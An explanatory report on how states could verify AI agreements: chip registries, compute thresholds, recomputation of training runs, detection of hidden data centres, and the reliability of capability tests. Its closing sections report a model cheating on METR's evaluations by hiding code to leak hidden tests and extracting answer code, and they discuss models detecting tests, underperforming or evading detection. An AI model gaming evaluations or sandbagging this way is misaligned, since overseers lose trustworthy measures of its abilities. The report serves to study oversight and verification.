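A technology's civilian and military uses can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 American officials could not reliably tell Soviet space rockets from missiles, because both used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had become larger and stayed at well-known launch centres, so the dual-use problem largely disappeared from the missile talks. With satellites, the distinction became harder to draw. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and in the talks of 1978–79 the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. A Reagan administration report of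 1984 concluded that a ban would need inspections, which could create "an unacceptable risk" by revealing other secrets.

Data centres seem to belong in the dead zone too. Military and civil data centres use the same kinds of buildings and chips, and developers train models for both purposes in much the same way. An army may rent space in a commercial data centre, and converting a cluster from civil to military work can take only as long as loading a different model. Integration is also high, since the same hall may serve banks, hospitals and a defence ministry. Vaynman and Volpe predict that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges", because inspectors would need to see the inner workings of systems that states also use for many other purposes.

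Their evidence bears only indirectly on chips because they left out components such as microprocessors, which are not weapons in themselves. They believe most of the excluded technologies would fall in the dead zone, and no agreements limit those technologies, but they add that states had little to gain from limiting them. So the historical cases do not show whether states would agree to count chips if they thought it mattered.

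The prediction also concerns limits on military AI, which are more demanding than a duty of disclosure. If states had to declare every training run above a threshold, whatever its purpose, inspectors would only have to measure the size of each run, without determining whether it was military or civil. This would remove much of the first difficulty but not the second, because inspectors would still enter facilities containing other people's secrets. It would also work only without an exemption for defence. The EU and South Korea both have one, and if rival powers copied it into an agreement, inspectors would again have to decide which runs were military.

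Nuclear inspections became acceptable partly because they covered a small and isolated industry. For now, the sites that can train frontier models quickly are also few. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Inspecting that many would be expensive but not absurd, since the IAEA already covers more than a thousand nuclear sites. The same estimate puts the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000, which would be much harder to inspect.

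For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules about behaviour instead of capabilities. The incident channel between the United States and China roughly fits this approach, since it concerns what AI agents do to other people's computers. The drawback, they note, is that a state can respond only after the damage is done.

### Private owners

Unlike missiles, which governments own, most AI chips belong to companies. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The companies that develop AI models often don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their computing hardware and rent most of what they use from cloud providers.

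Domestic reporting is easier when a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, because two companies know about the same training run and a regulator can compare their reports. The provider knows how many chips it rented out and how much power they drew, and the developer knows what it trained on them. The developer could hide a run from its government only if the provider helped or didn't know about it.

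Disclosure between states is harder when private companies own the computing power. A president can order an army to open a silo, but needs a law to make a company admit foreign inspectors, and the company can lobby against that law. It will also have customers who never agreed to an inspection. Renting across borders can make it unclear which government must declare a training run, a problem that rarely arises with missiles. If a Chinese developer rents an American company's chips in Malaysia, any of the three governments might be responsible, and an agreement would have to specify which.

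### What could an inspector steal?

An inspector with access to a developer's computers might be able to copy the model and take it away, whereas one who examines a missile may leave only with useful knowledge. Copying the terabyte in the earlier example would take about 13 minutes over a ten-gigabit connection. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the protection of models, data and code as a basic requirement of any checking system. The risk of theft is the strongest reason why disclosure is harder for models than for weapons.

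Counting chips exposes less, but the inspector still has to enter the hall, and may learn which chips the company uses, how it connects and cools them, and how good its locks are. Some of that is commercially valuable, as Brazil's centrifuge designs were. According to Vaynman and Volpe, West German officials feared in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. The officials mentioned no danger to the rest of their defences, and they saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. Letting a rival inspect a data centre that also worked for the armed forces would be more worrying.

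### How a threshold ages

A treaty limit of 1,550 warheads means about the same after ten years, but a compute threshold becomes outdated as developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. In 2024 research published with Epoch AI, Ho and colleagues estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a wide range of five to fourteen months. Halving every eight months is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

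If a model needs 1e26 FLOP today and efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer could match it two years later with 1e26 ÷ 3² = 1.1e25 FLOP. At sixfold, slightly faster than the fast end of the estimated range, the developer would need 1e26 ÷ 6² = 2.8e24. At the slow end, it would need about 3e25. A law with a threshold of 1e26 would not cover the new model in any of these cases. The EU's threshold of 1e25 would just cover it at threefold but not at sixfold.

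The next table shows how long sites of different sizes would need, with H100s at 40% utilisation.

| Site | H100s | 1e26 FLOP | 1.1e25 FLOP | 2.8e24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 946 MW | 676,000 | 4.3 days | 11 hours | 3 hours |
| 42 MW | 30,000 | 96 days | 11 days | 3 days |
| 10 MW | 7,100 | 13 months | 45 days | 11 days |
| 1 MW | 710 | 11 years | 15 months | 4 months |

A developer that stayed below 10 megawatts, where satellites may miss it, would need over a year for the run today. If efficiency tripled every year, the same run would take a month and a half two years from now. If efficiency grew sixfold every year, even a 1-megawatt site, with cooling units like a hotel's, could by then finish the run in four months. Better chips would shorten all of these times. Efficiency gains therefore weaken both the threshold and the means of finding violations.

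The rate is more uncertain than the range indicates. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT argued in 2025 that much of the measured gain appears only in large models, and that small ones have improved far more slowly. If they are right, small hidden sites would benefit less than the table suggests. The estimates are also based mostly on how well models predict text, which is a poor guide to whether they can design a pathogen or break into a network.

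Meanwhile, the leading developers are using more compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that the compute used in frontier training has doubled about every six months for a decade, a rate that would multiply it by sixteen in two years. A fixed threshold of 1e26 operations would still catch the leaders, but it would miss followers who reach today's abilities with less compute. That is acceptable if disclosure is meant to show who is ahead, but not if it is meant to show who has a model that can do serious harm.

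In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn go further and think it highly likely that efficient designs will make existing thresholds obsolete. One example is Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. They also warn that developers might stop training just below a threshold to avoid regulation. Their examples are of savings in particular designs, and some of those savings are the developers' own claims. So far, the largest companies have used such savings to build more capable models.

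Legislators can keep a threshold useful by changing it. California's technology department must review the state's definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027, and the European Commission can lower its threshold. A treaty would be slower to amend, and each reduction in the threshold would cover more companies and smaller sites. The starting threshold is also open to dispute. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set a ceiling on training compute, and those ceilings range from 1e24 to 1e27 FLOP.

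### Training that a threshold misses

Distillation, which has no real equivalent in weapons, lets a developer train a model on the outputs of a more capable one and acquire much of its ability with a fraction of the computation. A foreign company with an ordinary subscription could collect the outputs and train on them in its own country, without any chips or weights crossing a border. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, New York's RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 covers models distilled from those above its threshold, while California's law does not mention distilled models. To apply a rule like New York's, a regulator has to establish where a model's training data came from, and a developer that copied a rival without permission has a strong reason to hide this.

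Distributed training spreads one run over several sites. Chips in a training run must constantly exchange updates to the model, so developers prefer to keep them together, but newer methods need less communication. The 30,000 chips in the example could be split among six sites of 5,000, each drawing about 7 megawatts, which is too little for satellites to detect reliably. The run would take longer than 96 days because some chips would wait for updates from other sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect a state that breaks an agreement to prefer this method. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres, and that tracking chips is more reliable than looking for buildings.

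Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise than the first stage of training. The chips can spend much of their time generating the model's attempts at problems, which looks like answering customers. A law can count this computation towards the training total, as the EU does, but an inspector who relies on power use or network traffic may not be able to tell that it is training. One of the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare sets a separate limit for later training, at a tenth of its main limit.

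A training threshold also ignores the compute used to run a model. A model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer or makes several attempts, so two models with the same training compute may differ greatly in what they can do. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, compared with 6 in training. The 30,000 chips could at best run a model with 50 billion active parameters at about 120 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies producing 120 tokens a second each. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors would have to monitor this use under many agreements, and that this is difficult because they would need to know of every copy.

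The number of chips a country has still limits how many copies of an AI model it can run and for how long. A declaration of chips therefore remains informative as developers shift computation from training to use, while a declaration of training runs becomes less informative.

### Is AI simply unverifiable?

An agreement about software alone is largely impossible to verify. The usual argument that AI agreements can be verified is that frontier AI also needs a great deal of hardware, which comes from few factories and sits in large, hot buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into three tasks: controlling the chips that inspectors know about, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They think the first two remain possible as the threshold falls, since inspectors can follow each chip individually, but the third eventually becomes impossible because small sites look like ordinary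 buildings. If inspectors did track all new chips, however, they would mainly need to search for hidden ones once, at the start.

That first search would be difficult. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in its records to the companies that own them, but has located only 15% in particular buildings. It attributes about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million with no known owner. The run in the example needs 3% of that million. Governments may know much more than Epoch AI, which relies on public information, but even a count that covered 99.8% of all chips would miss about 40,000.

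The evidence on data-centre size is also thin. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one open study, which covered sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be hard to conceal. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards, which might also become useful for training as efficiency improves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists smuggling and rented capacity abroad as other ways to evade a count.

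The hardware reply is therefore strongest for very large runs, and assumes that inspectors can enter the chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. TSMC's dominance would help less with chips that Huawei makes in China, because foreign inspectors could count those only if the Chinese government let them into the factories.

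## Can a declared training run be checked without exposing secrets?

Foreign inspectors could probably check a large declared training run without seeing the model, if the host let them install equipment in its data centre. Researchers have designed most of the procedure and built small parts of the equipment, but they do not appear to have published a test on anything close to a frontier run. Ruling out a second, undeclared run is harder, because inspectors have to account for chips that nobody has shown them.

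### What inspectors need to establish

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 specialists, split each half of the problem in two. Inspectors would need to establish that:

- the developer really did the computation it declared
- the resulting model has the properties that the rules require, such as a low enough score on a test of dangerous abilities
- the known data centres did no other large computation
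- there are no large data centres that inspectors do not know about.

If developers had to report only the size of a run, inspectors could skip checking the model's properties. The other three points all matter because anyone who cheats will exploit the weakest check. A 99% chance of spotting a false record does little good if a second site has an 80% chance of staying hidden.

### Six layers of evidence

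Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three that use equipment and three that rely on people. Each could in principle cover all four points, so one layer could catch a violation that another missed.

**Security features in AI chips** give the fullest view of a computation. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software, which could then issue a signed certificate for every job, stating which code and data produced which model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, protects the developer's secrets by running an agreed program on encrypted data and releasing only the result. Lawfare reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated an exchange in which each party kept its data private.

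A hostile state would be much harder to defend against. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020, and that in 2024 Intel counted 55 flaws in similar technologies made by itself and AMD. Manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws after production. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

**Network taps** are separate devices that copy data passing between chips or servers, so inspectors can compare it with what the declared run should produce. This data can include parts of the model, so the taps must not pass it on in readable form. Owners could add taps to existing data centres, but to cover every link between individual chips, manufacturers would have to redesign connecting hardware that is often proprietary.

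**Analogue sensors** measure things like power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals. These readings reveal roughly how hard the chips are working but little about what the chips are computing, so the sensors expose less than taps do. They are also less precise, so a small hidden job could fit within the margin of error. Good precision might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

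**Whistleblower programmes** would let staff see parts of their employer's declaration in confidence, meet inspectors regularly and report violations for a reward. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a secret run would normally depend on many people staying silent. Governments could start such programmes quickly. But a state could use a small, closely watched team, and fewer people will know about a run as AI systems do more of the research.

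**Interviews** could reveal a violation through inconsistent answers, though nobody knows how well a prepared group could lie. They need no new technology, but an engineer might accidentally reveal a trade secret, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on which questions inspectors may ask.

**National intelligence** already exists and doesn't need the host's permission. It may also reveal far more than the host would agree to show. But other governments can't easily check an intelligence agency's claims.

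Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, it would escape all three 12.5% of the time. But a small and loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, so those two layers would add less protection than this calculation suggests.

### A declared run, step by step

Suppose the developer in the earlier example lets foreign inspectors check its run of 1e26 FLOP on 30,000 chips over 96 days.

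The developer first registers the chips, listing their serial numbers and locations. Inspectors count them, compare a random sample with the manufacturer's records, and install cameras to show that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could do this immediately if they had access to the building.

Future chips might report their location by answering messages from servers in known places. Signals travel at most about 300 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is no more than 300 km from the server. The chip would sign its answer with a private key, a secret number that only that chip should hold. Anyone who extracted the key could send the same answers from another location. China's reaction to possible tracking in Nvidia's chips also suggests buyers may not welcome the feature.

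During the run, the developer saves the model's state at regular intervals, dividing the run into segments. With 10,000 segments, each lasts about 14 minutes and uses 1e22 FLOP. The record of a segment includes the model's parameters, the training data, and the state of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters).

The developer keeps these records and gives the inspectors only a cryptographic hash of each one. A hash is a short string of fixed length that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different hash. With a good hash function, there is no known practical way to reconstruct the file from its hash or to make a different file with the same hash. The inspectors therefore can't read the record, but they would notice if the developer later swapped it for another.

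Hashes are far smaller than the saved states they represent. If the model and optimiser together take up an assumed 12 bytes per parameter, each saved state of a one-trillion-parameter model takes up 12 terabytes, and 10,000 of them take up 120 petabytes. The 10,000 hashes, at 32 bytes each, take up 320 kilobytes.

The order of the records also matters, because each segment must start from the state where the previous one ended. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a vector commitment, which fixes every item in a list and its position, and lets the developer later open one item without opening the rest. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes commitments at every training step, with special hashes to keep the record from becoming too long to produce and check.

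A hash proves only that a record has not changed since the developer committed to it, and the developer could have invented the record in the first place. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) therefore proposes network taps that produce signed hashes of the traffic as it passes. The signature shows which device produced each hash, and the developer's record would have to match these hashes too.

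The inspectors pick segments at random, but only after receiving the commitments, because a developer that knew the choice in advance could falsify the other segments. If neither side trusts the other to choose, they can use a coin-flip protocol. Each side picks a secret number and sends the other a hash of it, so neither can choose its number in response to the other's. Both then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the segments.

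The inspectors then repeat the selected segments and compare the results with the saved states. This requires the model, so it has to happen in a place from which the inspectors cannot remove anything. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster" in which the inspecting side supplies and operates the chips, so that it can trust the result. The host controls the room, blocks wireless signals and checks what people carry out.

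Recomputed results will rarely match the recorded ones exactly, because computers round numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different totals. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which deals with commercial fine-tuning, requires recorded data to match their hashes exactly but lets recomputed numbers differ within a tolerance. If the tolerance is too wide, cheating can go undetected, and if it is too narrow, it produces false alarms. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer might engineer data or code so that a false record passes the test. Researchers have designed countermeasures to some of these tricks, but the problem remains unsolved.

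Finally, the cluster reports only pass or fail for each segment. Three hundred of these results contain at most 300 bits of information, while a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits.

### What 300 checks can show

If 1% of the segments are false, a single random check has a 99% chance of missing them, and the chance that 300 checks all miss them is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The next table gives the chance that every check misses, assuming the run has many more segments than inspectors check.

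| Share of segments that are false | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 5% |

As with New START's missile inspections, sampling catches large violations much more reliably than small ones. In the example, 1% of the run is 1e24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, so a 5% chance of missing it might be acceptable. Cankaya argues that a state trying to cheat secretly is easier to deter than an open attacker, because one failed check can expose the cheating.

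The number of segments also affects how much computing time and storage the checks require. With 10,000 segments, 300 checks repeat 3% of the run, which would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s about 87 days. With a million segments of eight seconds each, 300 checks would take less than a day, but the developer would have to store 12 exabytes, a hundred times as much as with 10,000 segments. If inspectors chose their samples daily, they could let the developer delete the rest, but nobody could later check the deleted parts of the run.

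An honest run can also fail a check. If hardware faults made one honest segment in 10,000 fail, 300 checks would raise a false alarm in about 3% of honest runs. A cheat could also blame a real violation on a fault. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn how often it fails, and agreeing on an investigation that ends with a finding of either error or malice. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and moving to more intrusive checks or a temporary halt if doubts remain.

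### Chip time missing from the record

Recomputation checks only the work that the developer recorded. A developer could record one run honestly and use spare capacity for another.

If the developer in the example actually achieved 50% utilisation instead of 40%, its chips would produce about 1.25e26 FLOP in the same 96 days. The extra 2.5e25 FLOP would be enough for a hidden run two and a half times the EU's threshold.

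Baker and colleagues propose looking for declared work that seems unnecessarily slow, chips that use more power than the work requires, and physical signals that don't match the declared work. Repeating some segments on similar chips would help by showing how long they take. But inspectors also need to estimate the best performance the whole cluster could achieve, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

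Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler check for chips that a developer says it uses only to serve customers. The chips could be arranged in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from customers but not the updates that large training runs normally exchange. Inspectors would need to examine the wiring but not the code. This method would not check a cluster that the developer openly uses for training, and more efficient distributed training could weaken it.

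Cankaya considers totals such as a model's training FLOP too coarse to expose covert development. He wants evidence that can identify every piece of work the chips do, because the rules he has in mind cover how people use models as well as how they train them. Less certain evidence could be enough for a rule that requires disclosure of only very large runs.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Sales records are a natural place to start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that authorities collect several years of records from chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. Inspectors could then visit the buyers and count their chips. For new chips, Baker and colleagues propose taking random samples and checking who has held each chip, and where, from the factory to the scrapyard.

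If many chips are missing, inspectors have to look for buildings that could house them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a 10-megawatt site can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, and that its cooling equipment is conspicuous. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. The largest sites also need transmission lines that satellites can see. An industrial plant with a similar power supply could hide such a site, and the 2025 draft agreement suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter.

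Electricity records can show an unusually steady load, since most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But chip factories, paper mills and large hospitals also draw power around the clock. A 0.1-megawatt site is one of millions of customers of similar size.

| Method | Whose help inspectors need | Published evidence of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Chipmakers and sellers | Epoch AI traced 78% of frontier chips to an owner |
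| Satellite images | Nobody's | One test found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones |
| Electricity records | Power companies | No known detection rate |
| Intelligence | Nobody's in the host country, officially | No known detection rate |
| Whistleblowers | Staff, and preferably the host government | No known detection rate |

Neither published figure measures success against a state that is hiding a site, though intelligence agencies may do much better than open research suggests.

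Hiding a site can also create new evidence. Baker and colleagues point out that a state building an underwater data centre to avoid satellite detection might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and that company's staff could reveal the project. An ordinary warehouse would need fewer specialists but be easier to search.

### Two estimates of the time needed

In a 2024 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, Scher and Thiergart concluded that states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon. Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but probably could after five years of serious effort.

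| Question | MIRI report | Oxford report |
|---|---|---|
| What could states do now? | Inspect data centres and count declared chips | Verify some other agreements, such as pooling resources for a shared project |
| How long would less intrusive checks take? | Under two years to design and test one device, then time to fit it; years of research for most other methods | A few years of intense work |
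| What would they need? | Physical access, which can often replace missing technology | Special devices in data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides have verified |
| What do the authors assume about governments? | Strong political will | Reluctance to expose military and other secrets |

The disagreement is mostly about access. With enough inspectors and cameras, one government could start checking another's chips before the more private methods were ready. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too. They also assume that training across many small sites will become nearly as efficient as training at one. Their proposals have to work under all of these conditions, which partly explains why the proposals require more equipment and time.

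The MIRI device is a secure processor beside the AI chip, in an enclosure that could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. The processor could save parts of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. Owners could fit such devices to existing chips, which would be quicker than waiting for a new generation of chips.

The cost and timetable are both uncertain. Harack and colleagues expect some agreements to require "major investments". Cankaya, who also works at MIRI, wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At $30,000 each, the 30,000 chips in the example cost $900 million, so his targets would be under $90 million and ideally under $9 million.

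The UN Scientific Advisory Board found even wider disagreement about mechanisms built into the hardware. Experts' estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Five years could also be too late for some rules, because if efficiency tripled each year, a given model would then need only 1/243 of the computation.

Some of the same people worked on the main reports. Scher contributed to the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage contributed to both that report and Baker and colleagues' paper. The reports' agreement that verification is possible is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if fully separate teams had written them.

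### Prototypes from the past year

The most relevant hardware tests are still small. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's own pilot, which combines network taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Such a rack typically holds a few dozen chips, compared with 30,000 in the example. The start-up Lucid Computing is running a testbed with H100 servers where researchers can try to defeat verification methods. The companies' descriptions of this unfinished work do not establish how well the systems resist a determined cheat.

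*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would hash all traffic entering or leaving a cluster. A passive splitter would copy the traffic by dividing the light in an optical fibre. The gateway would also remove hidden signals, such as messages encoded in the timing of data packets. The paper estimates that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. It does not address how to find undeclared computers, which even a perfect gateway would not detect.

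Other researchers are studying whether electrical signals can expose false declarations. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current that H200 chips draw during training, customer service and other work. In some recordings, training is hidden within work declared as customer service, which is close to what inspectors would have to detect. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) examines a similar approach using side channels, which are unintended sources of information about a computation, such as heat, sound or radio signals.

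Software for recording training is more developed, but it has been used on much smaller models. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a working system that records signed hashes while it trains models on simple tasks with images or tables. Its users can then check that nobody has altered the model or data. Scaling this up would mean recording the work of thousands of chips without slowing them much.

Zero-knowledge proofs could one day let a checker verify a training run without repeating it. Such a proof shows that a computation is correct without revealing the private information behind it. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports a time of 803 seconds for one such proof of a model's response to a request. Its own lighter method adds less than 1% to the operator's work, and checking takes about 0.1% of the original work. These figures are for using a finished model, and a frontier training run involves vastly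 more computation.

*AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, says that proving which version of a model is running is tractable with current methods. Checking how a developer trained it is harder. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed cryptographic proof of training as needing research. It also found no prototype of a system that starts a large run only after every party to an agreement has signed its approval. Such a system would need a rule for cases where a party does not respond.

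### Obstacles if the methods work

Each government would distrust hardware from the other. A backdoor, meaning a secret way to control a device or read its data, could let the host falsify a result or let the inspectors steal a model. Cankaya proposes that each side repeat the work on its own equipment and compare the results, so that neither has to trust the other's chips. This would be awkward if one side uses Nvidia chips and the other Huawei's, because developers would have to adapt their code and the two types of chip may round numbers differently.

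American export controls would also complicate checking a Chinese run inside China, because American inspectors might need to bring in advanced chips that China cannot freely buy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. China would then have to send a copy of its model outside the country, or at least outside its sole control.

Fear of espionage may persist even if the equipment releases very little information, because slow leaks endanger training methods much more than model weights. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that copying a model with 70 billion parameters through a leak of five kilobits a second would take over three years. At the same rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 50 years. But a ten-megabyte file of training code, which might contain the developer's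 most valuable ideas, would take less than five hours.

Registering chips exposes less than recomputation does. Baker and colleagues consider information about who owns computing power less sensitive than how it is used, and they note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Governments might therefore accept a chip registry before recomputation.

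Military data centres would be the hardest to include. If a treaty exempted them, a state could complete the example run at an exempt site with 30,000 chips. Including them would reveal which bases had large AI clusters, although managed access could hide some equipment and documents. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which is easier for new buildings than for existing ones.

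Someone also has to pay for the equipment before governments know whether they will use it. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading type of verification device, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025. Even the higher total is less than 2% of the assumed price of the chips in the example. Governments have little reason to order millions of devices until they have an agreement, but they may hesitate to negotiate it until the devices have passed serious tests. Chip registers, interviews and whistleblower programmes could begin sooner because they need much less new technology.

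## Can a report of a model's capabilities be trusted?

To rely on a report of what a model can do, a government needs to know how the testers got the result, and preferably to have taken part in the testing. Two honest testers can get very different results from the same model, as happened with two OpenAI models in 2026. Governments that test models withhold much of the detail that another state would need in order to check their findings. Even a sound test covers only the model that the developer handed over.

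### Why capability is harder to declare than compute

The size of a training run is calculated in FLOP using a formula, so two people with the same records should get nearly the same number. Capability has no such unit, and a test result depends on which tasks the testers choose, which tools they give the model, how much computation and how many attempts they allow, and what they count as success.

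Chance also affects test results. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 ten attempts at attacking a simulated company network, and it completed the attack once (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). If the model's true success rate is 10%, a second team that repeated the ten attempts would have a 35% chance (0.9^10) of seeing no success, and could honestly report that the model had failed the test. The two institutes also limited the model to 100 million tokens, and a larger allowance might have produced more successes.

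### The three time horizons of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the non-profit research group METR (2026) tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person. It does not measure how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). A model that completed nearly all the ten-minute tasks, half the four-hour tasks and few of the day-long ones would have a time horizon of about four hours.

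METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It counts a model as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

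| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

A company that wants software written as instructed would reasonably count cheating as failure. A cyber security agency might count it as success, because a model that finds and exploits a flaw in its own test has shown a skill that worries the agency. But the model may still be unable to do the original task. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating also affects the result. It left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

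METR, an outside tester, did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its main conclusion was still that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, but it had to rely partly on other test scores from OpenAI, the model's developer, to reach that conclusion.

### The two scores of GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends partly on how many actions the player needs. People can solve all the games. An AI model plays through a harness, software that shows it the state of the game and passes on its moves.

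ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its own models. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

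With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score also depended on how much reasoning the testers allowed, rising from 17.5% at the "low" setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, the model scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including "none".

Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to test how well a model does with its developer's own features. It now publishes both scores, but news coverage can easily omit the labels. Many outlets compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the lower figure came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made this mistake. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had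 shown in July that GPT-5.6 Sol's score was just as sensitive to the setup.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure, as expected from a company selling a model. If an international agreement restricted any model that scored above 80%, the company would have a reason to report 62.7% instead, which would be equally true. The agreement would therefore have to specify the harness and the reasoning setting as well as the test. Officials worried about danger should usually want the higher figure, because a capable attacker would also use the best available tools.

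### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may perform below its ability, or follow rules it would break in ordinary use. METR saw signs that GPT-5.6 Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. A developer could also deliberately make a model underperform. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that a sufficiently advanced system has shown its full ability.

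Low scores are therefore weaker evidence than high ones. If the questions are new and the testers catch any cheating, a model can't easily fake an ability it lacks.

METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, because OpenAI had noticed incidents inside the company and shared them. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. Testers could not determine whether it had by examining the finished model before release, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

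### What governments test and publish

UK AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Both bodies depend on developers' consent.

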